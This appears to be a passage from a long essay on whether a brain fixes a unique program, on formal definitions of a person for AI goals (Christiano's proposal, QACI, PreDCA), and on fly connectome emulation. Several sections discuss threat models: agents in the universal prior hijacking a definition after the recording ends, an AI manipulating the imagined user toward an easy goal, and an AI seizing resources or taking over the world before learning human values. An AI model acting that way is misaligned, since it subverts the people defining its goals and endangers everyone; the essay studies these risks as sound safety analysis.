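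Chalmers also accepts that a brain implements many automata at once, which describe different parts of it at different levels of detail. He considers this harmless because each description is objectively true or false. But having several true descriptions is a problem for someone who needs a single program to define what Anna wants.

### Translations that fit any algorithm

Researchers studying artificial neural networks have recently run into the same difficulty. They can record and alter anything in a network, so they can test claims about implementation that nobody can yet test on a brain. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define implementation by what happens when an experimenter interferes. Let L be the physical system, H the program, τ the map between their states, and ω the map that pairs each intervention i on the system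 with one on the program. The requirement is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Interfering with the system and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the interference and then running the program. The experimenter may also recode the system's variables before grouping them into larger ones, as long as the recoding loses no information.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small circuit that takes two pairs of symbols and outputs "alike" if both pairs match or both differ. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and compares the results. A second circuit stores the result for the first pair, computes the final answer directly from all four symbols, and copies that answer to its output. No part of this circuit stores whether the second pair matches, but the two stored values imply it. For example, if the first pair matches and the final answer is "alike", the second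 pair must match too. After recoding, the second circuit therefore implements the obvious algorithm. To change the implied result for the second pair, an experimenter would have to rewire the circuit, not just switch one part on or off.

Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that if recodings are unrestricted, a network that gives the right outputs implements every algorithm for its task that it is large enough to hold, provided that, roughly speaking, it loses no information from layer to layer. Geiger and colleagues describe this as a stronger triviality result than Putnam's. Testing interventions ruled out Putnam's claim about the rock, but it can't rule out these implementations, because the recoded network matches the algorithm under every intervention.

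The result gives reason to doubt that a causal definition of implementation can settle the matter without a limit on the recodings. It does not show that Anna's brain implements every program with her policy, because brains have loops and noise, and nobody has shown that they meet the theorem's conditions. Even knowing that the necessary recodings existed, Sutter and colleagues found them very hard to learn. By contrast, when researchers trained a network on the task with two pairs, a simple rotation of its internal variables was enough to reveal the obvious algorithm.

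Geiger and colleagues respond by separating implementation from explanation. They accept even the strange cases as implementation, because the recoding does give an experimenter control of the system. But they think a good explanation should also predict what the system will do with new inputs or after further learning. This standard favours programs whose variables are native to the way the system works. It seems sensible for Anna as well, but it ranks programs by how useful they are to an investigator, and several might be equally useful.

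### A gate that is both AND and OR

The programs in Sutter's theorem need elaborate maps, so one might hope to get rid of the rivals by banning such maps. The philosopher Oron Shagrir has an example that survives the ban. His gate has two inputs and one output, all of them voltages between 0 and 10. If both inputs are below 2.5 volts, so is the output. If both are above 5, the output is above 5. In every other case it lies between 2.5 and 5. Call these three ranges low, high and middle. An observer who treats everything above 5 volts as 1 and the rest as 0 gets one function, and an observer who draws the line at 2.5 gets another:

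| Inputs | Output | Line at 5 volts | Line at 2.5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

If the line between 0 and 1 is set at 5 volts, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If the line is set at 2.5 volts, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so the gate computes OR. Both descriptions hold for every possible input, and each divides a continuous scale at a single point. Shagrir stresses in *In defense of the semantic view of computation* (2020) that the two programs run at the same time, in the same place and in the same physical properties. On a laptop running a browser and a music player,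 by contrast, one can point to separate activity for each program.

Larger circuits can be ambiguous in the same way. An observer has to keep the same line throughout a circuit, so four of these gates in a row give either four ANDs or four ORs. Shagrir therefore adds a gate that computes AND wherever the line falls. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if at least one is low, and middle otherwise. If the two kinds of gate alternate, the circuit computes AND, AND, AND, AND with the line at 5 volts and AND, OR, AND, OR with the line at 2.5. He argues that a machine built this way could run two very complex programs of equal size. The example shows that strict conditions on implementation do not by themselves guarantee that a system runs only one program, but it gives no evidence that brains run more than one, and Shagrir doesn't claim that most physical systems do.

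### Proposed tie-breakers

An obvious way to choose between programs is to prefer the simplest. This works well against Putnam's mappings, which become enormous lists of unrelated states over a long run. It doesn't help us choose between AND and OR for the gate. Swapping "low" and "high" throughout the gate's description leaves the description unchanged, but turns the dividing line at 5 into the one at 2.5 and AND into OR. So any measure of simplicity that treats low and high alike must give the two programs the same score.

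Causal structure looks more promising. Shagrir discusses a proposal by Matthias Scheutz to take the grouping of states from an established physical theory, such as circuit theory, and start with the automaton that captures all the causal structure at that grouping. If the theory distinguishes all three ranges, the result is a gate with three values. Both AND and OR can be derived from it by treating two of the three values as one. This is a real advance for someone defining a person, because the full description is determinate even when its summaries conflict, but it still leaves open which summary to use.

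In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) argue that a measure of a system's own dynamics can determine the level at which to describe it, once an investigator has fixed the boundary, the interface and the permitted interventions. They were replying in part to Lerchner (2026), who points out that one voltage trace can be read as Beethoven's Fifth, as a transformed version of the same music, or as stock prices. Ma and Kanai agree that such labels are arbitrary, but they hold that a choice of variables and interventions is different because it can be shown to be wrong if the predicted effects don't appear.

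One measure Ma and Kanai mention is effective information, which is how much an intervention on a system tells an observer about what comes next. If the inputs are set to each combination equally often, the gate with three values has nine combinations, and its output is low once, high once and middle seven times, which gives 0.99 bits. AND and OR each have four combinations, with one output occurring once and the other three times, which gives 0.81 bits. The gate with three values therefore scores higher. But dividing by the information needed to specify the inputs (3.17 bits for nine combinations and 2 bits for four) reverses the order, with 0.31 for the gate with three values and 0.41 for AND and OR. Ma and Kanai themselves say that different criteria can select different levels in one system, but neither version of this measure distinguishes AND from OR.

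Others appeal to function, meaning what the gate is for. If an engineer built it to sound an alarm when either of two doors opens, it is an OR gate. Nobody designed Anna's brain, so a theory of this kind has to find functions in evolution, learning or her interactions with her surroundings. According to Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, some philosophers look to a mechanism's immediate inputs and outputs, while Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2025) look beyond these to the environment. Relying on evolutionary function is risky when the aim is to extract Anna's decision procedure. A circuit that once helped her ancestors find food may now drive her craving for nicotine, and what the circuit evolved to do might not match anything she wants.

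The last way to choose between programs is to look at how the rest of the body uses the output. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) illustrates this with a system that counts as AND or OR depending on what receives its output, even though the system itself behaves the same way in both cases. Suppose Anna's brain contained Shagrir's gate, with one input for her craving, another for how tempting the company is, and an output that went to her hand. AND explains her smoking if her hand reaches for the cigarettes only when the output is above 5 volts, and OR explains it if any output above 2.5 volts is enough.

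Philosophers disagree about what kind of fact determines which function a physical system computes. Shagrir describes a gate that gives a high output when either input is high, attached to a robot arm. In one wiring, a touch sends a high voltage and a high output moves the arm, so one touch is enough. In the other, a touch sends a low voltage and a low output moves the arm, so it takes two. He thinks that what the voltages represent determines whether the gate computes OR or AND. Frances Egan answers in *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir* that causal facts about voltages and movements determine this, and that talk of representation comes afterwards. Her answer works for the arm, because its movements differ between the two wirings. *Miscomputing Individualistically*, an essay for an online philosophy conference, defends a stricter view, on which neither a system's surroundings nor its role in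 a larger system affects what it computes, so the arm could not settle whether the gate computes OR or AND.

Appealing to how the output is used has a practical limit too. Suppose the output also goes to whatever lets Anna report how she feels, and she says "I could do with a cigarette" whenever it passes 2.5 volts, while her hand still needs 5. The gate is then AND for her hand and OR for her speech. Or suppose her hand has three settings and hovers over the packet when the output is in the middle range. Somebody must then decide whether hovering counts as reaching, which raises the original question again about her hand instead of the gate.

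Andre Curtis-Trudel accepts the relativity and holds that a system has a unique computational identity once someone fixes a scheme for labelling its states. Copeland and Shagrir (2026), in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, describe cases in which a fixed system could be computing any of several functions and there is no fact about which. Anna's brain responds in definite ways to whatever happens to it, so it does not run every program. But the proposal still faces a problem, because the choice among the programs that do fit may depend on a labelling scheme that her brain doesn't supply.

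### Resolve, or no resolve

The choice matters because programs that agree on all of Anna's behaviour can differ in what they represent. Let c be 1 when she has a craving and r be 1 when she feels resolved not to smoke, and suppose she smokes when c = 1 and r = 0. A second program replaces r with m, which is 1 when c and r are equal and 0 when they differ, so she smokes when c = 1 and m = 0. The two programs agree in all four cases, and each can be recoded into the other without loss, like the circuits that compare pairs. An extraction procedure that looked for a resolve against smoking would find a variable for it only in the first program.

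If one group of cells tracked r and no group tracked m, Chalmers's requirement of separate regions would favour the first program. But trained neural networks usually spread each piece of information over many units, and if Anna's cells carried a mixture of c, r and m, an investigator could read off any of them. Further experiments might still help. Suppose nicotine patches remove her craving and leave her resolve as it was. In the first program only c changes, from 1 to 0, but in the second m also changes from 1 to 0, so the patches seem to do two things at once. The standard that Geiger and colleagues propose gives a reason to prefer the first program, because it is likely to predict the effects of the next treatment better.

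Evidence of this kind could rule out many rival programs, but not all of them, because some differ only in where they draw a line, as the two readings of Shagrir's gate do. If the signal for Anna's craving sat at 3 volts all afternoon, she would have a craving on one reading and none on the other. Anyone who hopes to match a brain with a decision algorithm made of beliefs and preferences, as June Ku has proposed, needs a rule for such cases, and more accurate voltage measurements will not provide one.

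## Defining a person mathematically without building the upload

A mathematical rule could specify Anna's program without anyone choosing it by hand, and the program might even be too large for any computer to run. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog essay, compares this to letting n be the number of primes below 2^(2^100). That gives n an exact value, although no computer will ever count that high. Mathematicians can still estimate roughly how large n is, because the prime number theorem implies that about one in 8.8 × 10²⁹ of the numbers in that range is prime.

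Christiano used the same idea in 2012 to define a goal for an AI. The AI would form beliefs about what the upload would conclude and act on those beliefs. It wouldn't need to run the upload, just as a mathematician doesn't need to count the primes. The EA Forum entry *Indirect normativity* uses the term for any approach that specifies an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

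### From a recording to a goal

Researchers give a volunteer, say Anna, various inputs and record what her brain does, using the most detailed imaging they have. They then define Anna as a mixture of all the programs that reproduce this record, D, with shorter programs counting for more. This definition, H, consists of the data and a formula, so researchers could write it down without being able to calculate anything from it.

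Christiano then places this person in front of an imaginary computer, T, with unlimited speed and memory. T can be described with existing mathematics, as a Turing machine with an input tape or a version of Python that never runs out of memory. Anna could first make her surroundings pleasant, then simulate colleagues or copies of herself and spend as long as she liked on the question of what the AI should do. To guard against endless loops started by mistake, a safety rule could stop any calculation that took more than, say, a million years. But she would eventually need calculations of any length, so no such rule can protect her from every loop.

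At the end, Anna or her successors return a number, U, and the AI's goal is to make U as large as possible. With unlimited computation, the people in the setting can work out how the AI behaves in the outside world and return a high number if it behaves well. They could steer it in detail this way, for instance by returning a high number only if it replaces itself with a different kind of agent.

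A commenter worried that if Anna's calculations include a model of the AI, the AI might behave in a way that leads her to settle on a goal that is easy to satisfy. Another participant answered that she should exclude the AI from her calculations at first, like any other untrustworthy program, and include it only once she knew how to do so safely. She would have to be very careful, since nobody outside the setting could correct a mistake.

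### How the weighting works

The weights come from the universal prior, which goes back to work by Ray Solomonoff in the 1960s. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. If ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and P_p(D) is the probability that p gives to the record, then

w(p) = 2^(−ℓ(p)) × P_p(D)

A program that cannot produce the record gets no weight. When Anna receives a new input x, the definition gives her response y the probability

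H(y | x) = Σ w(p) P_p(y | x, D) / Σ w(p)

where both sums run over all programs.

Suppose programs A and B fit the record equally well and A is 10 bits shorter. A gets 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight of B, or 99.9% of the total if there are no other candidates. If A would answer "yes" to a new question and B would answer "no", then by definition Anna answers "yes" with probability 0.999.

A longer program can outweigh a shorter one if it fits the recorded answers better. If B gave each recorded answer 10% more probability than A did, it would overtake A after 73 answers, because 1.1⁷³ is about 1,050, which exceeds the 1,024-fold advantage A has from being shorter. The number of programs that give the same answer also matters, since 1,024 different programs of B's length that all answered "no" would together have as much weight as A.

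A program's length depends on the language it is written in. A translator between two languages has a fixed length, which limits how far their measures of length can disagree. That limit may be thousands of bits, though, so a program that is 10 bits shorter than its rival in one language can easily be longer in another. If A and B predict different data, enough data will outweigh the choice of language. But if they agree on everything researchers could record, and differ only over what Anna would conclude after a thousand years in front of T, the choice of language can determine what she wants.

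Solomonoff's approach to prediction favours short programs. Sterkenburg (2026) criticises the claim that this approach provides a foundation for Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. Sterkenburg also explains why, roughly, the approach cannot both run on a computer and learn every pattern a computer could produce. The argument generalises one by Hilary Putnam. For any prediction method that a computer can carry out, a computer can also produce a sequence of 0s and 1s by always choosing the digit to which the method gives the lower probability. The method then gets every digit of that sequence wrong.

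So no computer can calculate H exactly. This is acceptable for a definition, but any real AI would have to approximate H, and different approximations might give different results for Anna.

### When the shortest program is a whole universe

In *Hazards for formal specifications*, published about four months before his proposal, Christiano (2011) described a flaw in definitions of this kind. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour may be essentially a description of the universe, in which case we would have learned nothing about the person in particular.

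Suppose that 10,000 bits are enough for the laws of physics and the starting state. The program must then locate Anna's recording. Picking out one atom among 10⁸⁰ takes 266 bits, and picking out one picosecond since the Big Bang takes another 99. Even with several thousand bits for a rule that reads the data off the right atoms, the total stays below 20,000. A direct description of a brain with 100 trillion synapses would need 10¹⁴ bits, even at one bit per synapse. Unless that description compresses extraordinarily well, the program for the universe gets practically all the weight.

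If the laws involve chance, the program has to specify the outcomes that led to Anna, or else give her recording a tiny probability. Each outcome as random as a fair coin toss adds one bit to the program, and billions of years contain a great many such outcomes. Describing her brain directly might then take fewer bits.

The winning program has no place for a new input. It contains Anna and reproduces everything she did during the recording, but she never sat in front of T. One could add a rule for inserting a message from T into the simulated world. The rule might change the light at her retina, the pixels on her screen, or the past, so that somebody had typed a different message. All these rules fit the record equally well, because they apply only after the record ends.

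One defender of the proposal acknowledged the problem of separating the human from the rest of the world, but expected clever tricks to solve it. An obvious trick is to penalise programs that take a long time to run. A mild penalty hardly helps. If the penalty for running t steps is log₂ t bits, it adds only 399 bits for a simulation of the universe that takes 10¹²⁰ steps. A fixed limit on the number of steps would work better, since following one brain takes far fewer steps than following a universe. But researchers would need to set the limit high enough to allow a good model of the brain, and nobody knows how high that is.

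Christiano also considered a simulator with far greater resources than the person under study. Such a simulator might predict the experiment by simulating it, or might change the person's surroundings to control the result without the person realising. He thought changes to the measure of complexity might deal with individual hazards, but he saw no ready solution to all of them.

### Programs that imitate a person for a purpose

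*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out an argument that grew from the earlier worry about simulators. The universal prior covers every program, including those that simulate universes, and a lawful universe may take very few bits to specify. Conway's Game of Life, for example, produces rich behaviour from a grid of cells and a handful of rules. Xu thinks it quite likely that agents with preferences would appear somewhere in such a universe.

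If these agents work out that someone elsewhere uses the universal prior to make important decisions, they could reproduce the data perfectly up to the decision and then continue it in whatever way suits them. In Anna's case, the result is a program that matches all of D but, when the definition puts it in front of T, chooses a goal that benefits its inhabitants. Longer recordings would not expose it, because it departs from Anna only after the recording stops.

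Such a program can get more weight than an honest one because nothing in physics makes Anna's recording stand out. The honest program needs 365 bits to locate it. The agents can write their output in a place that is easy to specify and concentrate on recordings that matter. If specifying the place takes 20 bits, choosing the recording takes 200, and the rest of each program is the same length, the agents' program is 145 bits shorter and gets about 4.5 × 10⁴³ times the weight. These figures are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If choosing the recording took 400 bits, the honest program would be shorter and get more weight.

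*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that nobody can compute the universal prior, so agents inside the programs cannot use it or simulate anyone else who uses it. A commenter replies that the agents need only an algorithm more efficient than the one they are trying to influence, and that problems usually have many algorithms that differ greatly in efficiency. I would not call that proof, but anyone who approximates H on a real computer uses a limited algorithm, and it is hard to rule out that a hypothesis contains a better one.

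Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, describes a deeper objection that he used to find persuasive, though he has since changed his mind somewhat. If the prior gives serious weight to our being in a simulation whose owners will interfere, perhaps we should take that possibility seriously too, in which case the prior is working properly. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, a list of posts last edited in February 2026, also includes a 2022 post in whose title Charlie Steiner says that the prior is malign but that this is not a big deal.

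The defence Wyeth describes works better for predictions than for definitions. A forecast of what will appear on a screen should perhaps allow for interference by simulators. But a definition of what Anna wants should not depend on what a simulator would write after her recording ends, even if simulators are common.

### A definition that an AI cannot use

Christiano expected the AI to make good guesses about U from the start. People can see that Anna would not want the AI to torture anyone, so an AI that reasons as well as people do should see it too.

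A commenter tested this with a variant that replaces the brain data with a cryptographic hash, a string of digits that is easy to calculate from the data but reveals almost nothing about it. The definition of H then first searches all possible records for the one with this hash, and continues as before. If the hash is long enough to match only one record, the new definition picks out exactly the same Anna. People who know where the hash came from can still say that torture is probably bad according to U, but an AI that has only the formula cannot, because even for a 256-bit hash the search could take around 2²⁵⁶, or 10⁷⁷, attempts.

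Christiano replied that the AI could borrow the models people use to predict one another, or ask people. The commenter objected that the AI would need a usable model of a human before it could borrow those models, and that it was unclear what it could ask about torture, which nobody knows how to define formally.

The reply seems to work if the AI can learn about the world in the ordinary way. An AI that found good evidence that the hash came from a woman's brain scan could infer a lot about U without reversing the hash, much as people do. But this inference depends on how the AI treats ordinary evidence about a mathematical object, which the formula for U doesn't specify. Christiano himself worried that an AI using the universal prior for its beliefs about its surroundings might conclude that it lived in a simulation and draw strange conclusions from what it saw.

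A further concern is what the AI would do before it understands its goal. One participant expected it to gather resources first and learn what people value later, perhaps after destroying them. Another thought that an AI clever enough to take over the world for the sake of U could also see that it should do so without destroying anything. This participant was more worried that the AI would not manage to do anything at all on realistic hardware.

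### Handing the problem to imaginary people

Porter thought the plan avoided the real work. He compared it to dealing with global warming by building a city on the moon, and said the only reason to choose it would be having very little time but enormous computing power. When told that the AI would merely reason about the imaginary researchers, he predicted that its diagnostics would report that it needed a computer a billion times more powerful.

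A defender was suspicious of this, because people make educated guesses about what they will think tomorrow without simulating their own brains. A strong AI should likewise be able to make probable guesses about what a researcher would conclude. Christiano's own justification was that humanity faced a threat of catastrophe, so he thought it made sense to concentrate on avoiding death and leave the philosophy to someone with more time. In a later essay, *Indirect decision theory*, he still thought people might be able to delegate even the theory of how to make decisions to an AI.

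Delegation is reasonable if the delegate is better placed to do the work, and unlimited time and computation would surely help Anna. The plan also commits its designers to fewer philosophical views, which is why a commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* preferred it to a design with stronger assumptions about the nature of ethics.

But whoever builds the model of Anna makes decisions that she cannot undo. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger. Hunger makes people less charitable and worse at reasoning, which is a reason to leave it out of the model, but it also lets them understand suffering. The essay concludes that the plan hides decisions about values inside decisions about implementation.

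Long reflection could change what Anna wants, and her new surroundings bring other dangers. She starts alone and has to create a working community. With unlimited computation she could search every possible future for the most attractive one, and *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* explains why this is risky. Some possible worlds are terrible but pass every test she thinks to apply, and an unlimited search will find them. She might also reason about distant agents who make threats. In the comments on *an argument against indirect normativity*, one participant agreed that something of this kind was a weakness of the approach.

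Selfish preferences cause a different problem for Christiano's construction. Suppose Anna mostly wants a long and comfortable life for herself. The Anna in front of T has the same preference, but by "myself" she may mean the person in front of T. She could then direct the AI to look after that person instead of the woman who sat for the recording.

### A question stored on a laptop

Tamsin Leake's QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval, draws the boundary around a computer file instead of a brain. An AI generates a large file of random text and sends it to a user's computer. The user thinks about it for a day and sends back another file. The rest of the AI starts up only after that, with a goal that depends on what the user would have answered if the first file had contained a question instead of random text.

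One day is short, so the plan links many days. The first imagined question might ask for a utility function that represents human values, and each later question would contain the previous answer and ask the user to improve it. The chain ends when an answer begins with an agreed phrase followed by formal mathematics. No imagined user needs to remember the previous days, because the files contain the work so far.

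Leake and Persson, at a research group called Orthogonal, have written out the mathematics of QACI. They consider every universe that an idealised quantum computer could generate, give more weight to those with simple starting states, and search each one for the question file. In 2011 Christiano identified a hazard, which is that the shortest program that fits the data could describe a whole universe. QACI accepts that universe, including the user, her body and her room, so it doesn't need to separate her from the world.

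To locate the file, the mathematics considers pairs of programs, f and g. The program f splits a state of the world w into the question q and everything else, τ, and g puts the two back together. Replacing q with a different question q′ of the same length gives a new state of the world:

f(w) = (q, τ),  w′ = g(q′, τ)

Suppose a tiny world has the state 1101 0110 0011, with the question in the middle four digits. Inserting the question 1001 gives 1101 1001 0011. A rival version of g might do the same but also flip the world's first digit whenever the question begins with 1. It handles the real question, 0110, correctly, but wrongly changes the rest of the world for half of all possible questions. The extra condition makes the rival longer, and if that condition takes 20 bits to write, the rival gets about a millionth of the correct version's weight.

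The mathematical definition runs the universe forward from w′ and searches for the user's answer. Once the first file is described, finding a second takes little extra information, because both searches can share the same instructions for reading the laptop's memory, and each then adds only a date and a range of memory. In the formal version, the question is roughly "return a good scoring of actions". The answer, read as mathematics, gives every available action a score, and the AI looks for an action with a high score.

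Much of Leake and Persson's work is meant to prevent other people from planting the files. Someone in the distant future could copy the question and arrange a convenient answer, so the definition gives more weight to the nearest suitable state of the world and less to programs that take long to run. The question must also sit between two very large bodies of identifying data, which might include the AI's code and a copy of Wikipedia. A signature on each answer should make it too hard for the extraction program to invent an answer itself. The signature has to come from a function that people can compute but the AI cannot, perhaps because the function requires a quantum computer.

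These measures make hijacking harder, but Leake and Persson don't claim to have ruled it out, and for now they rely on the identifying data being distinctive enough. QACI also relies on weighting by simplicity, so agents inside some other short program might still gain from imitating the right laptop. QACI returns behaviour, so if Ben were the user and still told people what they liked to hear, it would return his polite falsehood.

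### Finding the user instead of asking her

PreDCA, a plan by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, gave Leake the idea of looking back to a person who existed before the AI. The name stands for precursor detection, classification and assistance. In PreDCA, the AI looks for agents that could have prevented it from running, works out which of them is its user, infers that user's utility function and tries to satisfy it. In both plans, the AI cannot easily improve its score by changing the user's mind, because the goal depends on the user as she was before the AI started.

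PreDCA is therefore a form of extraction, whereas QACI amounts to running a person for a day at a time. In Kosoy's scheme a candidate utility function V gets a weight proportional to

2^(−K(V)) / r(V)

where K(V) is the length of the shortest description of V, and r(V) is the share of randomly chosen policies that would do at least as well by V as the user's own policy does. A preference is a good explanation of somebody's behaviour if it is simple and few random policies would satisfy it so well. Suppose one random policy in a thousand would get Anna as much nicotine as she gets, while one in a million would do as well as she does at keeping her friends. The concern for her friends then gets 1,000 times the weight, unless it takes at least 10 more bits to describe.

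It is less clear how the formula would interpret Anna's wish to stop smoking. Every cigarette she smokes lowers her score for not smoking and so counts as evidence that she lacks the preference, although her willingness to take a pill that abolishes the craving is evidence that she has it. Leake proposed an alternative for a similar reason. She found it hard to predict whether the mathematics would pick out the part of the user's mind whose utility function people would want the AI to follow.

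PreDCA rests on a theory that Kosoy helped develop, presented in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. An ordinary AI that favors simple hypotheses needs a "bridge rule" to connect its model of physics to its own observations, and this rule may take more bits to describe than the laws of physics. A rule for a computer takes about as many bits as one for a random clump of dust in space, so the AI starts out considering it equally plausible that it is either. Kosoy's approach tries to avoid this problem by using hypotheses about which computations the physical world runs. That would also help identify a user, if the theory gives a good account of when a physical system runs a program.

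The two plans can work together. Leake suggested that a chain of QACI answers might end in a much refined version of PreDCA. The imagined users would then choose the extraction procedure, so the choice would depend on their judgement, as it does in Christiano's plan.

Neither plan appears to have reached a working system by October 2026. Leake and Persson believed they had filled in most of the critical details of QACI, but they were unsure how to combine the scores from different candidate worlds. They also listed the properties of the signature function without supplying one. Kosoy had renamed PreDCA "physicalist superimitation" by 2023 and continued to work on its underlying learning theory. Nobody can calculate the result of either definition exactly, so an AI would have to estimate it, and nobody has shown how accurate the estimate would be.

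## What has been reconstructed so far from brain tissue and from behaviour

A definition of a person needs data about that person, even if nobody has to run it. Christiano's definition starts from a recording of a volunteer's brain, and Kosoy's derives a preference from what the user does. Researchers have recently collected a lot of both kinds of data, mostly from fruit fly brains and people's survey answers. Nobody has yet turned either kind into a complete program for a particular person, but the attempts give some idea of which parts of Anna's program would be hard to get.

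### Wiring maps

A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. To make one, researchers stain the tissue with heavy metals, slice it thinly and image the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, reports that correcting the first complete map of a fly's brain took 33 person-years.

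That map came out in October 2024 and covers 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, but it leaves out the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In June 2026 a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a map of the brain and nerve cord together, with about 160,000 neurons. According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*, the team found that local circuits near the moving parts often control a behaviour, with no single command centre in the brain. So a program based on the brain alone may leave out much of what makes a fly walk.

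A map of a male fly followed in September 2026. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports more than 166,000 neurons, and The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reports more than 300 million synapses. That is six times as many synapses as in the 2024 map, with only a fifth more neurons, so the two projects presumably counted synapses differently. The researchers say they will need many more maps to learn how much brains vary within a species. That variation is the main thing to measure if we want to know what makes Anna's program different from Ben's.

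Mammalian brains are so large that researchers have mapped only pieces of them. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) describes a map of about a cubic millimetre containing some 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the consortium recorded activity from about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched films. Shapson-Coe and colleagues (2024) mapped a similar volume of human cortex, removed during surgery, and found about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. A whole human brain is about 1.4 million cubic millimetres.

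Computers can already simulate far more neurons than anyone has mapped. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, cite a simulation of a human-scale cerebellum with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses, which ran 600 times slower than real time. The simulation was not a copy of any particular person's cerebellum.

### What a fly's wiring predicts

The best evidence that a wiring map contains a useful part of the program comes from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. They simulated 127,400 neurons from the 2024 map with a very simple rule. Let v be a neuron's voltage, V₀ its resting voltage and g its current input. Then

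dv/dt = (g − (v − V₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

where T is 20 milliseconds and τ is 5. When a connected neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two, or falls by that much if the first neuron uses an inhibitory transmitter. A neuron fires when its voltage climbs from −52 to −45 millivolts. With these values, a resting neuron needs a simultaneous volley through about 160 excitatory synapses to fire.

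Shiu and colleagues fitted only one number themselves, the 0.275. They took the others from earlier experiments and models, and used the same values for every neuron. In terms of the formal definition, the program's changing state is mainly two numbers per neuron, and the wiring is part of a fixed rule.

When the team activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube, fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, the motor neuron fired in only 1 of 100 runs. The result therefore depends on this particular wiring, not just on the network's size.

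The team then tested 106 types of neuron in living flies, using light to switch each type on. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but 4 of them did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, which is probably the source of the 95% accuracy reported in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. But only 14 of the 106 types had any effect, so predicting "no effect" every time would have been 87% accurate. Across all 164 predictions that the team could test, 91% agreed with experiment. Excluding these 106, 84% did.

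Some of the successful predictions were surprising. Other researchers had suggested that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low concentrations of salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, except when the sugar was very strong, and experiments confirmed both predictions. In the grooming circuit, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same cell through 103 and 78 synapses. Someone looking only at these counts would probably expect both groups to activate the cell strongly, but the model correctly predicted that only the first would.

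These tests cover activity in the feeding and grooming circuits after an experimenter stimulates particular neurons. They are good evidence about those two circuits, but they do not test whether the model would behave like a fly for an afternoon, let alone like the individual fly whose brain was mapped.

### A claim to have uploaded a fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to groom itself, and eating. Its chief executive then announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years.

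Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something more modest. The team connected the brain model by Shiu and colleagues to an existing simulation of a fly's body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate chosen sensory neurons, the brain model runs, and the team's software reads the activity of a few neurons that carry signals out of the brain. The software converts this activity into simple commands such as "turn", "walk forward" or "groom". The legs then move under slightly modified versions of the body simulation's existing controllers, which had learned to walk by imitating real flies.

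A real fly has more than 1,000 of these outgoing neurons. The team used only a few and set by hand how strongly they affect the body. According to the team's account, the visual activity in the video is somewhat "decorative" because it hardly influences what the fly does. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are also largely missing, according to the same account, and the results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's full behaviour.

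*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique, points out that about 15,000 neurons in a real fly's nerve cord turn commands into leg movements, and that Eon simulated none of them. Its main objection is that the simulated body could already walk and groom without the brain model. A short script that made the fly groom when dusty, eat when it touched sugar and otherwise walk forward would have produced much the same video, so the video can't show whether the brain model did anything such a script couldn't.

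Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington made the same point with an experiment. They connected a simulation of the worm's nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk, which it did, although worms have no legs. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports this result. In the article, Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at Janelia, says that almost any random network might make the fly body walk if someone trained the connection this way. Philip Shiu, who now works at Eon, told the magazine that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

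The Transmitter says that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas Eon Systems describes hand-set links and controllers trained by imitation. In both accounts, the walking depends heavily on training outside the brain model, so it is weak evidence about the brain.

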